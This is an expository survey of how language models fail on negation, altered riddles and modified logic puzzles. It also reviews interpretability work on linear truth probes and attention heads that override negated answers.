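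Negation is a rule reversal. In a question about which city is or is not the capital of India, the content *c* is +1 if a candidate answer is the capital and −1 if it isn't. The marker *s* is −1 if the question contains "not" and +1 otherwise. An answer is right when *c* × *s* = +1.

| Candidate answer | "What is the capital of India?" (*s* = +1) | "What is not the capital of India?" (*s* = −1) |
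|---|---|---|
| **New Delhi** (*c* = +1) | Right. A model that overlooks "not" answers this. | Wrong. A model that overlooks "not" answers this too. |
| **Mumbai** (*c* = −1) | Wrong. | Right, as is any other city except New Delhi. |

The plain question is the common case and the negated one is the reversed case. Naming a random city answers the negated question correctly nearly every time, so a model that often fails it is doing far worse than chance.

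Yoon and colleagues asked each model the two questions in each pair separately. They counted how often the model's answer changed among the pairs whose plain question it had answered correctly.

| Model | Plain question right | Answer changed under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% |
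| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% |

GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to a question and its negation 52% of the time. Within the open Gemma family, larger models did better, and the largest changed its answer slightly more often than either commercial model. The rates varied a lot by benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer on 73.7% of pairs in one set of image questions but only 34.9% in a set about an invented world.

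Multiplying the two columns gives a rough pair consistency of 25% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 33% for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are slightly too high, because a changed answer can still be wrong. For example, a footballer who became a coach has two occupations, and a model that swaps one for the other has answered the negated question incorrectly. Changed answers were nearly always of the right kind, though, such as one city replaced by another.

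### A correction that is too weak

The more confident the six open models were in an answer, the more often they repeated it under negation, although the strength of this relationship varied from model to model. By contrast, someone who is certain that New Delhi is the capital of India should find it easy to avoid saying so.

Yoon and colleagues explain this by examining the internals of four of the open models. On their account, "not" suppresses the original answer and promotes a stock alternative from the same category, such as Paris among capitals, rather than making the model recall the original answer and then exclude it. In the failures, activations show the same effect, but too weak to overcome an answer with strong support. This is what they mean by weak suppression, and it explains the confidence result without assuming that the model overlooked the word "not".

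The account also predicts more failures when the stock alternative is the answer the model should avoid. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the answer changed less often when the original answer was also the model's most common answer under negation. This comparison is somewhat circular, because each repeated answer also counts toward making that answer the most common one. The internal evidence supports the stock alternative better than these counts do.

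Training on negated questions can make this worse. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Gemma 3 12B's rate of changed answers from 46.9% to 86.5% on the five benchmarks it had not trained on, but it replaced one shortcut with another. The tuned model relied on a small set of replacement answers, and this shortcut has reversed cases of its own. When the answer to avoid was also the one the model favoured, the rate fell from 34.2% to 18.8%.

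Yoon and colleagues' training method requires a larger correction when confidence in the original answer is higher. It reached 85.0% on the same five benchmarks, with much more varied answers. It also raised the score on the difficult cases slightly, to 40.2%, which is still low for questions with so many right answers.

### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, used negation on questions that, unlike those about capitals, have no known answer. They asked 16 models to agree or disagree with a proposal in each of 14 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The proposal is either that he should rob the store or that he should not.

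A model that agrees he should rob the store ought to disagree that he should not, because its verdict on the action should stay the same. Elkins and Chun therefore count a reply as endorsing the action if the model agrees with "should" or disagrees with "should not". This lets them test the model's consistency without deciding whether robbery is justified here.

They also used two longer proposals, such as that he should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store. Each model answered each version of each dilemma 30 times. Their *Negation Sensitivity Index* (NSI) is the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates across the versions:

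NSI = max *P_f* − min *P_f*,

where *P_f* is the endorsement rate under version *f*. A value of 0 means that wording made no difference, and 1 means that it reversed the verdict completely. The table applies the same calculation to the pooled rates for three groups of models.

| Proposal | Four small open models | Eight US commercial models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
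| Should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| Should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| Should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% |
| Largest swing, in points | 76 | 32 | 23 |

Pooling the models hides some of the change, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an index of 0.71, more than twice its group's figure, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both had 0.18. On the robbery dilemma, the US models' endorsement rate rose from 40% to 98% when "should" became "should not".

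The longer proposals differ in more than polarity. Someone may reject "he should not save his daughter if it means robbing the store" because it sounds callous, without having a view on robbery, so the first two rows give the cleanest comparison.

The small models disagreed with "should" proposals 76% of the time and with "should not" proposals 77% of the time. The scoring rule counts disagreement with a negated proposal as endorsement of the act. Their measured endorsement of robbery and similar acts therefore rose from 24% to 77% under negation, even though their replies barely changed.

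### What yes/no scoring counts as endorsement

To find out how much this matters, two annotators read 198 of the replies, including the models' explanations, and sorted them by stance, such as support, opposition, uncertainty or refusal. Of the 102 replies that the scoring rule had counted as endorsements, 39 (38.2%) were not endorsements. In 25 of those, the explanation opposed the action. The sample deliberately included extra negated proposals, where this error is most common, so the error rate across all the replies may be lower.

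The headline result is much smaller under the human labels, with endorsement at 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". This modest difference is in the opposite direction from the small models' swing, and neither figure is precise because there were so few replies. Elkins and Chun accept that the most extreme rates arose largely because the scoring rule counted opposition and refusal as support.

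Even so, the explanation contradicted the stated decision in 13% of the replies, and in 32% of those from the small open models. A model that explains why robbery is wrong but disagrees that the man should not rob the store has failed to handle "not", even if its view of robbery stayed the same. Failing to connect a view to a negated sentence is much less alarming than having a moral view that reverses with the wording.

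Someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required can also consistently disagree with both proposals. The annotators found only one such reply, so this can't explain much. The format may explain more, because models had to fill in their decision before their explanation, which measures a quick verdict rather than a considered one.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Negation reverses an answer with one word. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) instead took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the trick no longer applied. In one original, three girls share an umbrella on the way to school and none of them gets wet, because it isn't raining. In the altered version, it is raining and they have three umbrellas.

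Altered riddles are transformed cases because the familiar answer no longer fits. They are also reversed cases if the cue is riddle-like wording, which usually calls for a trick reading.

| | Worded like a well-known riddle | Worded like an ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs a trick reading** | Common case: one umbrella, three dry girls. It isn't raining. | Reversed case: an ordinary-looking question that hides a trick. |
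| **Needs a literal reading** | Reversed case: three umbrellas, three dry girls. Each girl has one. | Common case: an ordinary question. |

The study tested only questions worded like riddles. It can therefore show whether models answer as if there were a trick when there is none, but not whether they miss tricks in plainly worded questions.

Nine models answered each riddle ten times, with a one-sentence explanation. A hundred people, recruited through Princeton University, each answered three genuine and three altered riddles on paper. The figures below for individual models are estimates adjusted for differences between riddles.

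| Solver | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.4% | 38.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.1% | 53.4% |
| **Average of the models** | 84.9% | 50.7% |
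| **People** | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model on the genuine riddles and the worst on the altered ones. An evaluator who used only riddles from the internet would have ranked it first. People and models had similar averages across both kinds of riddle (65.8% and 67.9%), but they failed on different items.

The models' errors on altered riddles also suggest that the riddle-like wording is the cause, since 90.8% of them came from treating the question as a trick. People did well on the same riddles, so the altered versions weren't hard in themselves.

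### Memory that helps and hurts

Fascendini and colleagues also tested how well each model had memorised the original riddles. They gave the model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. All nine models could complete the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears.

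Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Within the set, a one-standard-deviation increase in how closely a model reproduced a riddle multiplied its odds of solving that riddle by 1.43 and its odds of solving the altered twin by 0.76. This pattern would be expected if the models were recalling an answer that no longer fitted the altered riddle. A general weakness at riddles would have lowered the odds for both versions.

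A model that has memorised a riddle can still solve an altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 91.1% of the altered ones right. The errors come from using the memorised answer without checking it against the new wording.

The comparison between people and models is uneven. The researchers excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, so most of the riddles were new to the people, while many had appeared in the models' training data. Someone who had heard the umbrella riddle a dozen times might also answer "it isn't raining" too quickly. The human scores show that the altered riddles are easy to read and answer, as a control should, but not that people resist a remembered answer better than models do.

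### Puzzles with one detail changed

In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 25 well-known logic puzzles. They wrote 149 variants by hand, changing a number or a condition so that the answer changed. For example, in a variant of a puzzle about measuring out four litres, one of the jugs already holds four litres. No pouring is needed, but a model answered that it takes one pour.

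They describe the best models as nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five small open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

"Phantom recall" refers to the stock solutions that models gave to altered puzzles that those solutions no longer fitted. Instructions to reread the question and avoid memorised solutions and unstated assumptions improved the open models' results by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

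### Mistakes or charitable readings

Hardly anyone asks, "What is not the capital of India?" A person who saw that question might reasonably assume it was a typo and answer "New Delhi." If models do the same, these tests partly measure how they treat odd requests.

One of the *Phantom Recall* variants provides direct evidence that this sometimes happens. Three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all go the same way and the probability of a head-on collision is zero. Several models answered 3/4, which is right for the well-known version where each ant chooses at random between two directions. One of these responses explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The model had detected the altered wording but treated it as a mistake, which many readers would excuse because the phrase is so clumsy.

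Yoon and colleagues didn't screen for this, and they told the model that checked their questions not to reject one merely because it would be unusual in conversation. But some of their questions use "by no means", which is unlikely to be a typing error. The intervention on stock alternatives also suggests that the result depends on which answers a model favours, and there is no obvious reason why it should if models were simply correcting typing errors.

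*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) better measures how much the wording matters. The researchers asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences containing words such as "probably" and "must". For instance, if Savir must be at the party, it follows that he will probably be there. They negated questions by asking either "Is it incorrect that…?" or "Is it not correct that…?" The two forms have the same literal answer, but in conversation someone who asks "Is it not correct that Savir will be there?" usually expects a yes.

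Average accuracy was 52.3% when the questions used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% when they used "not correct" or "not valid". Some strong models dropped much further. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%, and both mostly answered "yes" to the "not" questions. Sonnet's score probably means that it understood the questions as most English speakers would, even though 17.5% on yes-or-no questions looks like an almost complete reversal.

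Clear wording didn't fully remove the problem. Average accuracy was 69.9% for "Is it correct that…?" and 56.0% for "Is it incorrect that…?", and conversational habits don't easily explain the difference. Many of the weaker models favoured "yes" or "no" regardless of the question, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Odd or ambiguous wording can account for a large part of a negation failure, but an evaluator can't tell how large without testing a second wording.

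The objection is weaker against the riddle study, because an altered riddle such as the one with three umbrellas is an ordinary sentence, and 80.5% of people's answers to the altered riddles were right. The objection is also weak against Elkins and Chun's simplest pair, since "he should not rob the store" is normal English.

### Items with two good answers

Some altered puzzles have a second answer that is as good as or better than the intended one. In another *Phantom Recall* variant, a dog crosses a river without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The answer key says that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues marked "the river is frozen" as wrong, although the story rules out ice only by implication, through its setting on a hot, rainy day. They rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers. In this one, they asked whether a frozen river or a bald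 dog is more likely. A wrong answer to this item doesn't necessarily show that the model recalled the original riddle.

Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but while scoring they noticed that some genuine riddles had sensible literal answers and some altered ones could still have trick answers. In the best-known pair, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday. A horse called Sunday could still have carried him in, so they accepted that answer too. The table uses this more generous scoring. Under the stricter rule, people scored 36.7% and 77.4%, and the models' gap was wider.

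A few doubtful items remain. In one altered riddle, two fathers and two sons catch four fish, which is enough for one each. The answer key requires four people, but three also fit, because a grandfather, a father and a son include two fathers and two sons, and four fish are enough for them.

Another item fails as a test for a different reason. The original riddle asks which is largest, a circle, a square or a triangle, and the trick answer is the triangle because the word has the most letters. The altered version offers a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle. The right answer is the rectangle, but that word also has the most letters, so a model that still counted letters would get it right.

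With only 30 pairs, a few such items can shift a score by several points, but they can't plausibly account for the difference between 98.8% and 30.1%.

### Whether reasoning removes the gap

Most recent models can reason at length before they answer, and evaluators can often turn this off. Reasoning may help a model account for the extra "not" or the three umbrellas, so test results could depend more on this setting than on which model is tested.

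Fascendini and colleagues' best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, probably used extended reasoning, although they state that none of their responses did. They left the models' settings at their defaults, apart from switching off thinking in Qwen3.5. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), a study on an unrelated subject, set Gemini 3.1 Pro to the smallest reasoning budget the service accepts, and the model still produced reasoning on every call, typically about 300 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-5.4 produced none by default, and Claude Opus 4.6 has extended thinking off unless the user asks for it.

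So the riddle study very likely compared a reasoning model that scored 91.1% with models that answered immediately and scored 43.5% and 30.1%. This would explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues class as a thinking model, scored only 48.3% on the altered riddles. If it was also reasoning, then reasoning alone was not enough for a high score.

Elkins and Chun have a cleaner comparison because they tested two versions of Grok 4.1. The reasoning version had an NSI of 0.20, 57% lower than the other version's 0.47. This is one pair of models on 14 dilemmas, and the confidence intervals overlap (0.06 to 0.40 and 0.25 to 0.71). Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model's answers deterministic, did not reduce the sensitivity, so random variation doesn't explain it.

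*Phantom Recall* also reports a benefit from thinking, but it compares different models, so the 30-point gap between o3 and GPT-4o reflects everything that differs between them. The gap was 10 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 8 points between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o3's own score is more useful than these gaps, as it shows that a reasoning model still got four in ten variants wrong, though some of those variants were ambiguous.

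*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes the same failure in o3 and Qwen3-32B on altered competition problems and puzzles. The models sometimes registered a changed condition but then overrode it and used the familiar method. One of the patterns the paper identifies is labelled "Input Distrust", which fits the typing-error reading well, and longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to decide that the question is wrong.

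Reasoning may also raise scores by changing how a model interprets language. When someone says that some of the guests left, people usually take it to mean that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if they all had. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that several models stopped making such inferences and read the words more literally when thinking was on. GPT-5 became more literal as its reasoning effort rose, while the results for Claude models depended on the format of the question. Tests that use odd questions and literal answer keys reward literal reading, so a model could score higher on them without getting better at logic.

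Hasan and colleagues disabled step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so their scores are for immediate answers. Yoon and colleagues' main results give one score for each model and don't compare reasoning settings. The most recent figures in these studies, 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 60.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, are therefore hard to interpret, because the reasoning setting can change a model's score substantially. On a set of Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna scored 54.5% with no reasoning and 78.0% with the maximum, in the condition where it did best. Nobody has yet published the same comparison for the negated questions or the altered riddles, though it would be inexpensive to run.

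## Probes and internal mechanisms that give the opposite answer under negation

A model that answers "New Delhi" to "What is not the capital of India?" may have no internal process that handles "not", or it may have one but another part of the network outweighs the result. The answer is the same in both cases, so asking more questions of this kind won't distinguish them. With an open model, researchers can examine the activations instead. Some of the clearest reversals on record come from probes of these activations that are meant to detect whether a statement is true.

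### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a vector of activations for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. To build a truth probe, a researcher runs the model on statements known to be true or false and records the activations at one layer. The vector usually comes from the last token, often the full stop, because only that token's vector can depend on the whole statement. The researcher then trains a classifier on these vectors, without giving it the text.

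A linear probe has one weight for each number in the vector. If **h** is a statement's activation vector, measured from the average of the training set, and **w** is the list of weights, the probe estimates

P(true) = σ(**w** · **h**),

where σ turns any number into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If true statements lie further along it than false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

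Probes are usually scored by AUROC, which the clinical studies call AUC. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every true statement above every false one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it ranks every true statement below every false one. Multiplying the weights of a probe with an AUROC of 0 by −1 would give it an AUROC of 1, so the activations must contain the information. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off between "true" and "false", so if "not" lowered every score by the same amount, accuracy could fall sharply but AUROC would stay the same.

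### Truth probes that fail on "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained early truth probes on statements about several topics. The probes seemed to work very well, classifying statements about a topic left out of training as true or false, but almost none of the statements contained a negation.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these small neural network probes for a Meta model with 33 billion parameters. They tested the probes on scientific facts, such as "The earth orbits the sun", and on their negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Depending on the layer, accuracy was 81–83% on the plain facts and 37–41% on the negated ones. Adding the plain facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%.

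They concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data, and listed candidates such as "true and commonly believed" and "true and contains no negation". The second can't be the whole explanation. A probe that detected this feature would classify every negated statement as false and score about 50%, because roughly half of them were false. To score 37%, a probe has to use a feature that tends to indicate the wrong answer on negated statements.

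Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested close association as a feature whose correlation with truth reverses under negation. Paris and France are closely associated, which makes both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" look true. The probability a model assigns to text behaves in the same way. For plain statements about cities, LLaMA-2-70B's probabilities had a correlation of 0.85 with truth. For the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to separate likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at detecting truth on datasets with this negative correlation. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised better, so the models represent more than likelihood.

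### One direction that flips and one that does not

The mathematics of the failure is simple. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, approximated the activation vector of a statement as

**a** = **μ** + τ **t**_G + τ*p* **t**_P.

Here **μ** is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The *general truth direction*, **t**_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The *polarity-sensitive direction*, **t**_P, does so only for affirmative statements. With negated statements it points the opposite way, towards the false ones.

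In the earlier formula for rule reversal, *y* = *c* × *s*, the statement's truth τ is *y* and its polarity *p* is the marker *s*. Their product τ*p* is therefore the content *c*, which is whether Paris and France belong together when "not" is ignored. So **t**_P encodes the content, and **t**_G encodes the answer after the model has applied "not" to the content.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B from statements about six topics, holding out one topic at a time for testing. Classifying by either direction gave high accuracy on affirmative statements. On negated statements, accuracy was also high with **t**_G but nearly zero with **t**_P.

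Affirmative training data can't separate the two directions, because *p* is always +1 and a true statement lies at **t**_G + **t**_P from the average. A simple probe trained on such data points along that sum. A true negated statement lies at **t**_G − **t**_P, so the probe gives it a score of

(**t**_G + **t**_P) · (**t**_G − **t**_P) = |**t**_G|² − |**t**_P|².

This has the same form as the competition between two features in the Redwood experiments. If **t**_P is longer than **t**_G, the score is negative and the probe classifies true negated statements as false. If they are equally long, the probe performs at chance, and if **t**_G is longer, it classifies the statements correctly. The formula describes the average statement, and individual statements vary around that average.

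Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes the problem in principle, because the **t**_P terms cancel and leave only **t**_G. In practice, Bürger and colleagues' method, which trains on both, was 94% accurate on topics left out of training, and logistic regression on the same data did equally well. But on short role-played replies, such as an estate agent denying a termite problem, their method distinguished lies from truthful replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression, though there were only 104 replies.

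### From reversed to correct within one model

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer of their main model in detail. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate linear probe at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the probes only on statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on new statements of this form and on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

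The probes, trained only on affirmative statements, classified affirmative statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, their AUROC was near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so they ranked almost every true statement below almost every false one. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers, where the probes classified negated statements well. Testing only on affirmative statements would have made the layer 4 probe look as good as one from the middle layers.

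The lengths of the two directions explain the change. Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variation in the activations that each direction accounts for. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 0.38 and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive direction, whose share was falling. The formula predicts a reversed probe at layer 7, one near chance at layer 12 and a correct one at layer 16.

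The same sequence appears in an older model, LLaMA-2-13B. Marks and Tegmark plotted its activations and found that true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations along another. The two directions were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned in later layers.

Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as mainly capturing sentence polarity. This is a little misleading, because a probe that only detected "not" would give all negated statements about the same score and have an AUROC near 0.5. To get an AUROC near 0, a probe must use the statements' content. More likely, the early layers have already matched Paris with France but have not yet combined that match with "not".

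On that account, a reversed probe in an early layer doesn't indicate a defect in the model, because the probe reads an intermediate result and the model still has more than 20 layers in which to apply the negation. Poulis and colleagues also conclude that the two-direction picture at layer 12 captures a transition rather than a universal property of how models represent truth. Their measurements support this for the Llama model.

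### Whether the model or the probe is at fault

Levinstein and Herrmann blamed the probing method for failures under negation, but Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, put more of the blame on the model. For eight Llama models, they trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

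| Models | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned version | 6 of 6 |

More capable models did better. Bao and colleagues also compared four kinds of probe, from a simple difference of averages to a small neural network, which performed almost equally well on the stronger models. As a control, they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and retrained the probes on affirmative statements about animals. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the original probes had relied on something the model learned in training.

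An AUROC of 0.51 would count as success here, which is a low bar. Bao and colleagues also tested each model at a single layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, which is about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. I would roughly expect a model to succeed on four topics and fail on two at that layer, and the same model might have succeeded on all six a few layers later. So the table probably mixes differences between models with differences in how far each model's processing had progressed by the chosen layer.

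However, probing later layers doesn't always solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, and their probes still scored below 50% on negated facts. Their model was older, and their facts were more varied than simple statements about cities. Either could explain the difference.

Researchers cause part of the problem by training probes only on affirmative statements, which leaves any probe unable to distinguish the two directions. How badly the probe then fails on negated statements depends on the model and the layer.

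### Models that shift the right way and still answer wrongly

A truth probe shows what a model represents, but the model's answers may depend on something else. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connected representations to answers in six open base models, meaning models without chat training, each with roughly 7 billion parameters. They used 648 pairs of prompts, made from 162 questions in four templates. One prompt in a pair might be "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", which "frog" completes correctly, and the other "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which calls for something like "dog".

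A model gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right word had a higher logit than the wrong one. They also measured *sensitivity*, the share of pairs in which replacing "indeed" with "not" shifted the difference between the two logits toward the answer that is right under negation. Suppose "frog" leads "dog" by 6 points in the "indeed" prompt and by 1 point in the "not" prompt. The model still gets the negated prompt wrong, but the pair counts toward sensitivity because the lead shrank by 5 points.

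| Model | Positive prompts right | Negated prompts right | Preference shifted the right way | Negated prompts right, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

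A score near 50% could mean that the model is guessing or that the cue often overrides the concept. The high sensitivity makes the second more likely, because a model that ignored "not" would show no consistent shift.

However, a model could also pass the sensitivity test by becoming less sure of everything after "not", because its preference for "frog" would shrink. Zhou and colleagues replaced the two answers with random tokens 500 times, and the average shift was never as large. This shows that the shift is specific to the relevant words, but a general loss of confidence would affect those words most, so it could still explain part of the shift. Scoring several acceptable answers per prompt instead of one raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 53% and 64%, still far below accuracy on positive prompts.

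### Attention that restores the wrong answer

The last column of the table is better evidence because it comes from an intervention. Attention is the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each layer has many attention *heads*. Zhou and colleagues suspected that some heads in the later layers were promoting words that commonly occur with "amphibian", even when "not" came before it. They call these *shortcut attention heads*.

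To test this, they let the final position attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no meaning, from a chosen layer to the end of the network. Models already direct 64% to 80% of their attention to those two tokens on these prompts, so the change is less drastic than deleting layers. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points in all six models, while accuracy on positive prompts changed little. Reading the model's prediction from an intermediate layer, skipping the later layers, also helped, but less.

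These gains would probably be smaller on new prompts, because Zhou and colleagues tried each possible starting layer and reported the best one for each model, using the same prompts to choose the layer and to measure the gain. But the best layer was in the second half of the network in every model, and selection alone is unlikely to produce gains as large as Mistral's.

In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling attention in a few layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling it around layer 17 improved accuracy. The model seems to compute the negation and then partly undo it a few layers later.

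The components that handle negation also have effects that people can interpret. By layer 4, the activations over the negated phrase show almost perfectly whether "not" came before it. In the middle layers, attention brings a replacement concept to the final position. It promotes "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Zhou and colleagues used another language model to look for such words. They found them among the most promoted words in more than 80% of the examples, and found words related to the negated concept among the most suppressed in more than 30%. The test was lenient, since one related word in the top ten at any of nine layers was enough. Still, the results fit Yoon and colleagues' finding that "not" promotes an alternative, but often too weakly to make it the model's answer.

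Published training checkpoints of OLMo-2 show that the bias arises early in training, when accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply. Accuracy later rose and levelled off at around half. This loosely resembles the XOR model, in which a network learns the cue first and the combination later, if at all. The comparison is only loose because nobody knows how often OLMo-2's training text contained reversed cases.

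### Absent or overridden

The experiments support distinguishing between *absent* and *overridden* concepts, which is impossible using only scores on negated questions. A concept is absent if the model computes nothing that lets it treat reversed cases correctly. It is overridden if the model computes the right distinction and uses it to some extent, but other components influence the answer more.

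A probe that can find a concept is not enough to show that the model overrides it. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle whose stock predictions are always wrong. His nephew can forecast perfectly by reversing them, but the reversed forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle doesn't invest by them. Likewise, a probe can extract correct answers from activations that the model never uses in that way. Zhou and colleagues provide the further evidence needed for their prompts by showing that disrupting the middle layers makes negated answers worse, while disabling the later layers makes them better.

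Overriding accounts for only part of the failures. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 44.7 points lower on negated prompts than on positive ones, and disabling late attention recovered 17.3 of those points, or 39%. In the other models, it recovered between 22% and 41% of the gap. In the remaining cases, the model may have failed to compute the negation, other components may have outweighed it, or the intervention itself may have caused errors.

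Whether a concept is absent or overridden affects what an evaluator can conclude from a low score. In either case, the score refutes the claim that the model handles negation, because the user still gets "frog". But a low score is weak evidence that a model can't do something, as when a developer wants to rule out a dangerous ability, because a change in training or prompting might remove whatever was overriding the ability. Fixing an overridden concept might only require changing how the final layers weigh information the model already represents, while an absent concept has to be learned from reversed cases.

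### Probes that take shortcuts themselves

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn a cue just as the model can. Levinstein and Herrmann found a clear case of this with contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without truth labels by rewarding confident, opposite answers to paired statements such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect "not", which satisfies the training objective perfectly, but its accuracy was only 55%. The method includes a step that should have hidden the difference between affirmative and negated statements from the probe, but the step failed to do so.

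An accurate probe may still find a direction that the model hardly uses. Marks and Tegmark tested for this by adding a probe's direction to the activations of a false statement and measuring how far the model moved toward labeling it true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labeled the false statement true as confidently as it does true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, when the probes were trained on affirmative statements about cities, the direction from logistic regression scored 0.13 and the direction from a difference of averages scored 0.77, although the two probes were about equally accurate on the statements in this test. Adding negated statements to the probes' training data raised the scores to 0.33 and 0.85.

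Context also affects what probes detect. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed other sentences before the statement and found that probes often responded to sentences that should have made no difference. Their interventions still suggested that the model uses the probes' directions when it draws inferences from one sentence to the next. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth direction in these prompts was almost at right angles to the one in bare statements, and some probes trained on bare statements did much worse on the new prompts. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore be unreliable for monitoring conversations.

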